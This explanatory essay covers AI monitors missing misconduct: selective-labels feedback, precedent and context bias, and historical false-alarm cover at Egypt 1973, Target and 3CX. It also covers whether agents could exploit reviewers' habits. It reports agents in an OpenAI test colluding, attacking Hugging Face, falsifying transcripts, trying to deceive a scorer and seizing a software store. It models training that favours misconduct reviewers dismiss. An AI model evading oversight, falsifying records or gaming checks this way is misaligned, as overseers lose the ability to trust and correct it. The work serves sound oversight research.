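Some security software already learns from reviewers' verdicts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system by Turcotte and colleagues that imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically. According to *CORTEX*, such systems have reportedly cut workloads sharply with few misses. But any test that treats analysts' verdicts as the truth would count the four dismissed cases as correctly closed.

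### The selective-labels problem

Machine learning researchers call the underlying difficulty the selective-labels problem. It arises when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the true outcome of a case. The usual example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if the judge releases that person. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem.

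*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who keeps publishing new versions of a model. Applied to monitoring, version t of the monitor gives a session X a score f(X), and the session raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold τ:

O = 1 if f(X) ≥ τ, and O = 0 otherwise

The reviewer's verdict, Y, exists only for sessions where O = 1. A naive company would train version t + 1 of the monitor on only those sessions, so reviewers could correct its false alarms but not its misses.

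Loan companies face the same gap in their data, but they eventually learn which of their borrowers fail to repay, whereas a reviewer's verdict may be wrong. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a paper on fair decision-making, separates biased labels from missing labels, and the monitoring loop has both problems. In the first round, reviewers wrongly label four cases as harmless. After retraining, similar cases raise no alert and get no verdict. If the company assumes every session without an alert is harmless, it adds more wrong labels in every round.

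Doctors have studied a related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* explains, estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients get the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other fields with selective labels, including financial auditing and content moderation. Both resemble agent monitoring in that someone has to choose which cases to examine.

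Common performance measures can hide the damage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless. In the worked example, that share would be 99.6% despite the four missed cases. Miss rates can also be misleading. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that their miss rate would exclude any cheating that both of their AI review panels missed.

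De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail here. One such adjustment gives extra weight to kinds of cases that are scarce in the data, which can't help if every example of a kind has the wrong label. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistency to make up for some of the missing outcomes. That is reasonable if experts agree because they are right, but reviewers who share a habit of dismissing alarms also agree. Checking some cases at random would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the habit.

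### Harmless examples with reliable labels

Training on harmless examples doesn't have to make an auditor worse at its job. Rosu and Wang needed such examples to stop their auditor from wrongly flagging models with no planted misbehaviour. In their best set-up, these models made up half of each training batch. The auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%, and its audit quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

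The experiment differed from the loop mainly in its labels. Rosu and Wang had planted the misbehaviour, so they knew which models had none, whereas a company that trains on dismissed alerts knows only that a reviewer thought they were harmless. Rosu and Wang's training data were also split evenly between models with and without misbehaviour, so the auditor couldn't do well by clearing every model, as it could if misconduct were rare.

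### Looking up past cases

A monitor can also pick up reviewers' habits without retraining if it looks up how they decided similar cases. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with refund and claim requests. Language models decided each request under a written policy after seeing three past cases that were near-copies of it. The researchers kept the request the same and varied the facts and recorded decisions of the past cases.

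In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed its cooperative mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the records showed that similar requests had been denied, and in all six when the same records showed approvals instead.

Across 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by about 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by about 33. Luna's approval rate moved by 27 points even on the 45 requests it had decided the same way six times out of six without past cases.

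The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, as DeepSeek's approval rates show:

| Facts of the past cases | Recorded as approved | No decision recorded | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported approval | 44% | 33% | 6% |
| Supported denial | 74% | 59% | 29% |

Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 55% of the requests, so seeing rightly approved cases didn't make it more lenient. This may be because a doubtful request looks worse beside clearly good ones. DeepSeek was most lenient when the past cases should have been denied but were recorded as approved.

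The four missed cases in the worked example are mistakes of this type. If monitors behave as DeepSeek did, a store of correctly dismissed alerts might do little harm, but a few real cases wrongly recorded as harmless could do a lot. Only 4 of the 994 dismissals are wrong, but a lookup retrieves the most similar cases, so new misconduct that resembles those four is likely to bring them up.

Changing the recorded decisions on past cases moved approvals by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request being judged, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. An adversary would therefore gain most by closely imitating a case that reviewers had already dismissed.

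Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each stored case again before it was used as a precedent. Without this check, new decisions shifted by about 18 points when a random quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, and by 40 points when the errors were in the cases most likely to come up. The check reduced these shifts to 10 points or less, although the checking model added some errors of its own. In monitoring, a wrong verdict would stay in place if the checking model found the agent's excuse as convincing as the reviewer had.

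### Harmless material in the context

Everything a model reads before it answers is its context. For a monitor, this may include hours of routine work before a harmful action. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

If a long context makes the monitor worse at judging everything, the effect could be the closest thing a model has to tiredness, and a fresh context should help as rest helps a person. If the harmless activity makes the monitor more likely to judge later activity harmless too, the effect is closer to a habit. A higher miss rate alone can't distinguish the two.

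Even short harmless texts can change a safety filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI safety filters on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed about 11% of the filters' verdicts on the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. One passage had nearly as much effect as ten. But if a filter is usually right, most random changes to its verdicts will also be from right to wrong. The filters also changed their verdicts on harmless requests, which suggests that the extra text mainly made them erratic rather than lenient.

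Harmless examples can also help a monitor. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked models to find cheating in records of coding work, either one record at a time or in groups of up to ten. On a score that rewards both catching cheats and clearing honest runs, GPT-5.2 got 45% on single records and 63% at best in groups. Within groups, models were better at naming the type of cheating when 90% of the records were harmless than when 25% were, perhaps because they had more normal work to compare it with.

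Those models saw the records side by side and had no earlier verdicts to copy. On this evidence, seeing many harmless cases does not by itself make a monitor lenient. But even in the groups with the most harmless records, about one record in ten showed cheating, so the results can't show what happens when misconduct is rare.

### Monitors that accept excuses

A human reviewer's mistake can influence a monitor within a single session. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that models often classed cheating as harmless because the user in the record had accepted the result. One typical justification was that "the user explicitly accepted this". The user hadn't noticed the cheating, so the monitor was treating the user's mistake as evidence of innocence. Models were also too ready to clear an agent that openly described its own shortcuts.

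METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a more serious example from the attack on Hugging Face. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private software, with a description that made it look innocent. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that analysed the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", a message board where the attacking agents coordinated their work. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved.

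METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose, but it worried that summaries like these had given its staff too charitable a view of the attack. The staff could get somewhat better results by changing their prompts.

Neither example shows a monitor becoming more lenient with experience. The models accepted an explanation they found in the record, and might have done so with the first record they ever read. But a company that stored such verdicts, or trained on them, would make its monitor more likely to accept the same explanation again.

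### Monitors that build on their own verdicts

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Some questions came in a fresh conversation, and others followed 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were either about 90% "yes" or about 90% "no".

Earlier answers shifted the next one in the same direction by about five percentage points on average, and roughly twice as strongly when the model had been unsure beforehand. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, so the pattern differs from that of a person who gradually stops paying attention. The effect may also be smaller than reported, because about 7% of the responses could not be classified. In the worst case, they would reduce it to about a seventh of its reported size.

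A run of "no" answers had about 1.5 times the effect of a run of "yes" answers. In Temkit's tests "no" meant disapproval, but a monitor asked "Is this misconduct?" answers "no" to dismiss a case. A run of dismissals would be especially influential if the word itself causes the stronger effect, but less so if disapproval causes it. Temkit found signs of both. Starting a new conversation for each case avoids the problem.

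Yao and colleagues found a result in the other direction in a similar test. DeepSeek decided three clear-cut requests and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request about 9 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the 95% interval ran from 27 points less to 5 points more, so there may have been no effect.

One monitor's verdict can also influence the next monitor's. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seeing an earlier score for the same piece of work influences an AI judge. A second monitor that sees the first one's score is therefore less independent than it seems.

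The effect in these experiments disappears when the conversation ends, but retraining would make it last. None of the studies described here retrained a monitor on dismissed alerts, let it decide which cases reviewers saw next, and then measured what it missed. The loop in the worked example is therefore a prediction, although its separate steps are plausible.

Researchers could test this with sessions whose correct labels they know, such as the reviewed part of MALT. Reviewers would judge a monitor's alerts, and the researchers would train the monitor on those verdicts and repeat the process for several rounds. They would score each version against the correct labels and compare it with a second monitor trained on those labels from the start. If only the first monitor began to miss more misconduct, the reviewers' verdicts would be the likely cause.

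## How have human adversaries used false alarms as cover?

Egypt prepared its 1973 attack on Israel under cover of a military exercise. At the retailer Target in 2013 and the phone software company 3CX in 2023, security software detected real break-ins, but people didn't act on the alerts. It is harder to show that earlier false alarms caused these mistakes, and harder still to show that the attackers expected people to make them.

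### When the past record stops applying

A record of past false alarms usually covers a period when nobody was adapting their actions to the reviewer's habits. An attacker can wait to act until the reviewer has stopped taking alarms seriously.

An alert multiplies the odds of misconduct by the likelihood ratio, H/F, as in the example of 100,000 sessions. If misconduct and harmless activity are equally likely to produce a certain kind of alert, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer learns nothing from the alert.

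Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a month, each about either deleted backups or data sent outside the company, and ten of them are real. In the first month nobody tries to exploit the reviewer's habits, but in the second an attacker makes every real case look like a backup deletion.

| | Deleted backups | Data sent outside |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts, both months | 899 | 91 |
| Real alerts, first month | 1 | 9 |
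| Share that are real, first month | 0.1% | 9% |
| Real alerts, second month | 10 | 0 |
| Share that are real, second month | 1.1% | 0% |

If a miss is again 100 times as bad as a review, an alert is worth examining when it has more than a 1% chance of being real. In the first month, the reviewer should therefore examine the data transfers and dismiss the backup deletions. A reviewer who does the same in the second month examines 91 harmless transfers and misses all ten real cases.

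In the first month, an alert about backups was good evidence of innocence. Only 10% of the real cases involved backups, compared with 91% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio was about 0.11. In the second month, all of the real cases involved backups, compared with 91% of the harmless ones, so the ratio rose to about 1.1. The reviewer could then learn almost nothing from the fact that an alert involved backups, and the chance that such an alert was misconduct rose to roughly the 1% that applies to all alerts.

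Opening the alert helps only if something in it looks different from a false alarm. If the attacker deletes the usual kind of folder at the usual hour and gives the usual reason, each of those details also has a likelihood ratio of 1, so reading them carefully doesn't help the reviewer tell the attack from a false alarm. The reviewer needs a fact that the attacker doesn't control, such as whether anyone asked for the deletion.

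Attacks rarely imitate harmless activity perfectly, though, because they have to do something that harmless activity doesn't. In all three historical cases, some evidence didn't fit the innocent explanation.

### Egypt's exercises

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since 1967. About 80% of its army were reservists, and its defence plans assumed at least two days' warning to call them up. Calling them up was expensive, so Israel couldn't do it whenever Egyptian troops moved. If it had, Egypt could also have worn down the Israeli army at little expense by holding repeated exercises.

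Brookings' *Enigma* describes the first warning of 1973, which came in April from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider who spied for Israel. He reported that war would begin in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence considered this very unlikely, but the army called up some reserves. No attack came. When an Egyptian military exercise ended in May, many of the artillery units and much of the equipment for crossing the Suez Canal stayed near the front.

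In the autumn, Egypt announced another exercise, due to run from 1 to 7 October. It called up reservists, cancelled leave and moved ammunition forward, all of which an exercise could explain. It also took steps that made war look less likely, such as announcing on 4 October that it would send 20,000 troops home. Hardly any Egyptian soldiers knew the truth, so they behaved as they would on an exercise. When Israel later questioned Egyptian prisoners, it found that 95% had learned of the war on the morning it began.

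On 3 October, Aryeh Shalev, who headed research at military intelligence, briefed Prime Minister Golda Meir. He described the Egyptian build-up as an exercise, reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May, and judged the risk of war to be low. According to Brookings, she thanked him for calming her down. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later, and the war killed more than 2,600 Israelis.

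Shalev's reminder is the best evidence that an earlier alarm contributed to the mistake. But Meir's case differs slightly from that of a nurse who stops responding to a monitor, because the events of May gave her reason to trust the analysts who were dismissing the warnings, as well as to distrust the warnings themselves.

### Did Egypt create the habit on purpose?

Egypt certainly intended the October exercise as cover. The manoeuvres took place every year, so Egypt was at least making passive use of a habit that already existed. Active use would mean that Egypt had staged earlier alarms so that Israel would ignore the real one.

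*Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (The Week, 2026) gives a common version of the story, in which Egypt held exercises from May to August and Israel prepared for battle each time until it began to ignore them. But Brookings describes only one limited call-up before the autumn, and historians disagree about its purpose.

The prevailing Israeli view is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack that spring, and that Israel's preparations deterred them. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this, using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli government and military meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent in May, and that they called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, Egypt had hardly any alarm to exploit. Yet by October Shalev was citing May as a case where the analysts had been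 right, and that precedent could have influenced people even if they remembered it wrongly.

The evidence that Egypt staged exercises to get Israel used to them is therefore weaker than the popular story suggests. But even if Egypt had no such plan, the harmless exercises gave Israel little reason to be reassured. Suppose an observer had put the chance that Egypt was waiting to attack during a later exercise at 10%. Egypt would hold harmless exercises in the meantime whether it was peaceful or waiting for the right moment. Five in a row would be equally likely in either case, so the estimate should still be 10%.

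### The rival explanation

Many historians put more blame on a fixed assumption, known in Israel as "the concept", than on earlier false alarms. According to the concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, concluded that a "doctrinaire adherence" to the concept was its root cause.

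A strong enough assumption can outweigh good evidence even without a history of false alarms. At the end of 1972, Israeli military intelligence described the probability that Egypt would try to cross the canal as "close to zero". If an analyst puts the probability of war at 1 in 1,000 and then sees evidence 20 times as likely before a war as during an exercise, the probability rises only to about 2%.

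We can compare the explanations by looking at how Israel treated evidence that had no record of being wrong. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in. The defence minister and senior intelligence officers considered the warning too vague, though Israel sent some reinforcements to the Golan. Between May and early October, Syria increased its tanks near the front from 250 to 850 and its anti-aircraft missile batteries from two to 31. Shalev attributed the build-up to Syrian fears of an Israeli attack after an air battle in September.

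On 5 October, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which it had no reason to do for an exercise. The evacuation worried some people at army headquarters, but military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low.

The evacuation should have startled people who had merely grown used to exercises. They explained it away along with everything else, which suggests they dismissed the warnings mainly because of the concept.

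The two explanations reinforce each other, because every exercise that ended peacefully seemed to confirm the concept. Israel also failed to notice that the concept was becoming outdated. In August the Soviet Union supplied Egypt with missiles that could reach Tel Aviv, and Marwan had reported that Sadat, the Egyptian president, no longer thought he needed to match Israel's air force before crossing the canal.

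American analysts also mistook Egyptian and Syrian preparations for the 1973 war for exercises. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) notes that Sadat had "cried wolf" for two years by threatening war if there was no peace agreement, and that the manoeuvres resembled earlier drills. It calls the analysts' interpretation reasonable. But in September the analysts had also received reports that Syria was disguising preparations for war as training, and that Egyptian and Syrian forces would move "under the guise of training". These reports described the cover itself, so the resemblance to earlier drills should have reassured the analysts much less.

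The CIA essay lists other common explanations, including too much reliance on Israel's own judgement, faith in diplomacy, the belief that Sadat wouldn't start a war he expected to lose, and upheaval inside the agency. A single war isn't enough evidence to tell how much each contributed.

Accounts of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 disagree in a similar way. The Intercept (2023) cited a news report that Israeli intelligence had again mistaken attack preparations for an exercise, while Bar (2024), in *7 October*, puts more weight on misplaced confidence that the enemy was deterred.

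### Target

In November and December 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs what happened using press reports and outside experts, because Target had not finished its own investigation.

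According to those reports, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers around 28 November. On 30 November, the thieves installed software there to send the stolen data out of the network, and a separate detection system made by FireEye raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the thieves updated their software on the night of 2 December. Target's security team didn't react, and it hadn't allowed the FireEye system to delete suspicious software automatically.

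The FireEye alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", which gave staff about as little information as the bare category in some of OpenAI's messages. But the system had reportedly also identified the outside servers the data would be sent to. Data began to leave on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first FireEye alerts to prevent that. Target's executives said they didn't know about the theft until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

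Nobody quoted in the report explains why the security team didn't act. The committee's staff suggest that the team may have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently, but they don't report how often it did. Overwork or confusion about who was responsible could also explain the inaction. According to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014), Target's finance chief told the committee that the company was asking "hard questions regarding the judgments that were made at that time". This suggests that somebody considered the alerts and decided not to act, but it doesn't explain why.

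The thieves tried to blend in by disguising their software as a legitimate product and sending the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in the daytime traffic. Their timing fits the old security lore that Axelsson repeated about attacking during working hours.

But hiding from a detection system is different from expecting people to ignore its alerts. The Senate Commerce Committee report doesn't indicate that the thieves knew which alerts Target's staff usually dismissed, or even knew that they had set one off. The Target breach is therefore at most a case of passive cover, and may only be a case of staff failing to respond.

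### 3CX

The dismissal at 3CX is better documented, because its chief executive explained it. 3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet and had more than 600,000 customers. In 2023, attackers got malware into its desktop app before the company distributed it, so customers received the malware from a supplier they trusted. This is called a supply-chain attack. In its first official alert, quoted in Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* (2023), 3CX traced the problem to a component it had built into the app. WA SOC's *3CX Active Intrusion Campaign* (2023), a Western Australian government warning, adds that a malicious installer carried a digital signature, which normally reassures people that a program is genuine.

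SentinelOne (2023), a security company, reported that its software began to detect suspicious behaviour by 3CX's app much more often on 22 March. The software blocked and quarantined the installers by default. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other people's security products were raising the same alert. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) reported that 3CX's support team knew about the alerts for a week before it acted.

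Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, denied that the company had ignored the warnings. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email in which Galea wrote that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus scanners. VirusTotal gave the all-clear, so 3CX "considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive", which he said was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps for making calls over the internet). 3CX repeated the check a few days later and got the same result. Galea said the company understood the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike, another security company, supplied the details.

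Galea dismissed a true alert and later said that earlier false ones had made it seem normal. He was defending his company after the attack became public, so he had reason to make the decision sound careful. But he also admitted that 3CX had twice reached the wrong answer, which wasn't especially flattering, and the forum posts support the basic sequence of events.

3CX sought a second opinion, which many reviewers would not have done, but the one it got was weak evidence. SentinelOne had detected the app by its behaviour, whereas many antivirus scanners look for files that resemble known malware, which a newly altered program might not. Suppose new malware passes such a scan 90% of the time and harmless software passes 99% of the time. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91, so it reduces the odds of malware by only about 9%. Repeating the scan a few days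 later adds very little unless the scanners have been updated in the meantime.

The number of complaints wasn't much help to 3CX either. When a security product flags a popular update, many customers see the alert at once, whether or not the update is malicious. 3CX could have learned more by asking SentinelOne exactly what the app had done to trigger the detection.

The sources don't show that the attackers knew internet phone apps often set off false alarms. They chose a trusted program, which gave people an innocent explanation for its behaviour, but they would have had good reason to choose it anyway because it reached a huge number of computers.

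3CX's mistake delayed the public warning, but customers whose security software had already quarantined the installer didn't depend on 3CX's judgement, as long as they didn't override the block. At Target, by contrast, nothing happened unless a person acted on the alert.

### The cases nobody investigates

These three cases are well known because the defenders failed. Governments set up inquiries into disastrous surprises, and journalists look for the alert that somebody ignored, but nobody investigates when an exercise proves to be real training or when an analyst correctly allows a harmless program to run.

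Studying only the break-ins can make dismissing alerts look far more dangerous than it is. Suppose a security team dismisses 100,000 alerts over several years, and two of them came from serious break-ins. Investigators examine both break-ins and find that the team had dismissed a warning each time. Yet only 0.002% of the dismissed alerts came from a serious break-in. A manager who read only the two investigation reports might order the team to examine every alert, which would be impossible.

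The decisions at Target and 3CX are hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts their staff had correctly dismissed before. The Senate Commerce Committee report gives no such figure for Target, and Galea said only that false positives were "not unusual", so nobody can calculate how likely the alerts were to be true when people dismissed them. Hindsight makes the decisions even harder to judge fairly, because an investigator already knows which alert mattered and can ignore the thousands that didn't.

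A warning that leads to a successful defense can also look exactly like a false alarm. If a defender reacts and the attacker gives up, observers see only an alarm with no attack. For example, it is disputed whether Israel's mobilization in May 1973 deterred an Egyptian attack or whether no attack was coming.

| What happened in May 1973 | What kind of alarm it was | What Israel should have concluded in October |
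|---|---|---|
| Egypt wasn't about to attack, and Israel called up reserves as a precaution | False alarm | The analysts had been right once |
| Egypt was about to attack, and Israel's call-up deterred it | Hit | Calling up reserves had worked and might work again |
| Israel called up reserves for a parade | No alarm | Nothing |

If the second account is correct, Israel recorded a successful warning as a false alarm and then used it as a reason to dismiss the next warning. A reviewer who stops a suspicious task before it does harm, and later hears complaints about the interruption, can make the same mistake.

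The missing records also limit what the cases show about attackers' intentions. Egyptian leaders wrote memoirs about the war, but they had reason to present their deception as clever and carefully planned. Thieves seldom publish what they expected a security team to do, so the lack of evidence that Target's attackers counted on the team dismissing alerts is only weak evidence that they didn't.

The record also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, which biases it in the other direction. Target learned of its breach from the Justice Department, and 3CX needed CrowdStrike to understand what had happened. If no outsider had noticed, both companies might have kept counting the alerts from these attacks as false positives.

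## Could a misaligned AI agent use the same cover?

Nobody has yet shown an AI agent learning what human reviewers habitually dismiss and then disguising its misconduct to match. The closest evidence is from July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's tests tried to find out how a scorer would check their work, and some altered the record of what they had done. An agent could also benefit from reviewers' habits without planning to, because training may preserve whatever behavior they excuse.

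### What deliberate use would take

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and pursues some aim that its owners would reject, and destroying the company's backups would serve that aim. To do this under cover of its reviewers' habits, the agent would have to meet five requirements:

1. It knows, or correctly guesses, that its reviewers wave through backup deletions.
2. It can make the harmful deletion resemble a routine one.
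3. It behaves consistently across separate sessions, so that none of them gives the plan away.
4. It holds back until losing the backups would really matter.
5. It can do the harm through deletions alone, without any step that reviewers would examine.

Consistency is hard because a company may run thousands of sessions of the same agent. If each of 1,000 sessions had a 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, there would be about a 37% chance that none of them did. If each had a 1% chance, that figure would drop to about 0.004%. Egypt avoided this problem in 1973 by keeping its plan from nearly all of its soldiers.

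A more capable model would probably be better at meeting several of the five requirements at once, so guessing a probability for each and multiplying them together would understate the risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from the target. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the attacking.

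OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave each other notes in a shared software store. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw.

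The agents therefore put much of their effort into trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. METR had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The models classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer, though METR didn't have time to verify the classifications in detail.

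Some agents also learned to make their transcripts show a false result or a command other than the one that had run. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. Every case it found was a small, obvious test, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The expectation of oversight had changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was an effort to conceal, as *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) observes.

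None of this shows that AI agents can exploit reviewers' habits. The agents were trying to fool an imaginary automated scorer, which had no history of dismissing anything. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts were always thinking of the scorer, not people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about escaping human notice, and only weakly when they did.

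OpenAI's staff made one decision that looks a bit like a dismissal. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that on 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert flagged a "port sweep", in which something on the internal network was checking for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required, though agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before.

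A hacking test gives people an innocent explanation for signs of hacking, just as scheduled maintenance explains a network scan at 2 a.m. But the responders did investigate, so this wasn't a habit of dismissing alarms in the sense used here. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts the responders had seen before, and nothing suggests that the agents expected the responders to react this way.

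### How close the agents came

The agents worked hard to learn about the scorer but learned very little. Some arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the message board after their own runs had ended. The best documented of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but not that the check they feared was missing. The agents also tried to predict when their computers would reset, but several confident predictions based on a few observations were wrong.

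These agents got almost no feedback, because scoring happened after they had finished. The long-running model that learned an approval system's blind spots had an easier job, because it could try again after the system blocked its first attempt. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will find a way around any system if it gets enough attempts without consequences and can see what the system flags. If so, an agent that has to ask for permission could learn more about its reviewer than one monitored silently, because it gets an answer to every request. Nobody has tested this with human reviewers.

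There is better evidence that agents can make harmful actions resemble harmless ones. The agent that disguised its malicious change to Hugging Face's software called it temporary diagnostics, and another described a malicious file as a formatting test. METR doesn't report whether either description misled a person.

The message board gave agents some consistency across sessions. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models. Of 533 agents already on the board, more than 90% joined the attack. A few refused on ethical grounds, but their refusals didn't expose the others. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting people,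 but found none that did so.

The agents showed much less restraint. Their traffic had already crashed the software store on 4 July, which led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken control of it. Some did give up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn something about the scorer. One agreed to do so with most of its very large budget unspent. An agent that behaved well for months so that a later session could do harm would have to make a similar sacrifice. But the agents in July were after results within days, and many of those that volunteered thought they had already failed. Nothing in the incident shows an agent waiting patiently for the right moment. (A patient agent would look like a well-behaved one, so evidence of this would be hard to find even if it existed.)

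Whether a harmful act can pass for one of the false alarms that reviewers dismiss depends more on what the company lets the agent do than on the agent itself.

### Survival without a plan

Training can give an agent much of the same cover even if it has no hidden aim. Behaviour that scores well survives training, and a shortcut that reviewers always excuse can score better than honest work.

Suppose a developer trains an agent in rounds. At first, 80% of its runs are honest. In 10%, it switches off tests that its work would fail, and in another 10%, it deletes records of its failures and calls this tidying up. Reviewers catch 90% of the runs with disabled tests, but they are used to tidying up and catch only 5% of the deletions. An honest run scores 1, an undetected shortcut scores 1.2 and a run that reviewers catch scores nothing. The average scores are then:

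disabled tests: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

deleted records: 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14

In each round, training multiplies each behaviour's share by its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| | Runs with disabled tests | Runs with deleted records | All misconduct | Misconduct that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 20% | 9.5% |
| After 1 round | 1.3% | 12.3% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
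| After 5 rounds | about 0% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| After 10 rounds | about 0% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 1.6% |

The developer sees recorded misconduct fall by more than 80%, while real misconduct rises by more than half.

If g is the extra score from an undetected shortcut and q is the chance that reviewers catch it, the shortcut spreads when:

(1 − q) × (1 + g) > 1

If the deletions earn an extra score of 20%, they spread when reviewers catch less than about 17% of them. Catching one in five would be enough to reverse the trend. If the deletions earned no extra score, they would slowly become rarer, but they would still make up about 7% of runs after ten rounds, long after the disabled tests had vanished.

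A company can make the same mistake when it chooses which version of an agent to release. If one version disables tests in 5% of runs and another deletes records in 10%, these reviewers will catch misconduct in 4.5% of the first version's runs and 0.5% of the second's. The company would probably release the second version because its reviewers caught less misconduct, even though that version misbehaves twice as often.

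Training would have removed all misconduct except the kind that resembles what reviewers dismiss, so an agent that came out of this process wouldn't need any information about reviewers to get past them. It would behave the same way in every session rather than wait for an important moment, deleting records whenever that helped its score. The likely result is a lot of routine corner-cutting, with serious harm only when a deleted record happened to matter. Zhang's figures from ordinary coding sessions suggest that corner-cutting is already common among some users' agents.

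Real training is less predictable than this example. Penalising a model for disabling tests might teach it not to cheat at all, so the deletions would decline too. Or it might teach the model to distinguish cheating that reviewers catch from cheating they don't. thezvi worries about this second outcome and suggests that developers who find a model repeatedly trying to break out of its restrictions may need to restart training, or risk teaching it to hide its misalignment.

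There is some evidence that training can reward misconduct that checks miss. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July attack, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

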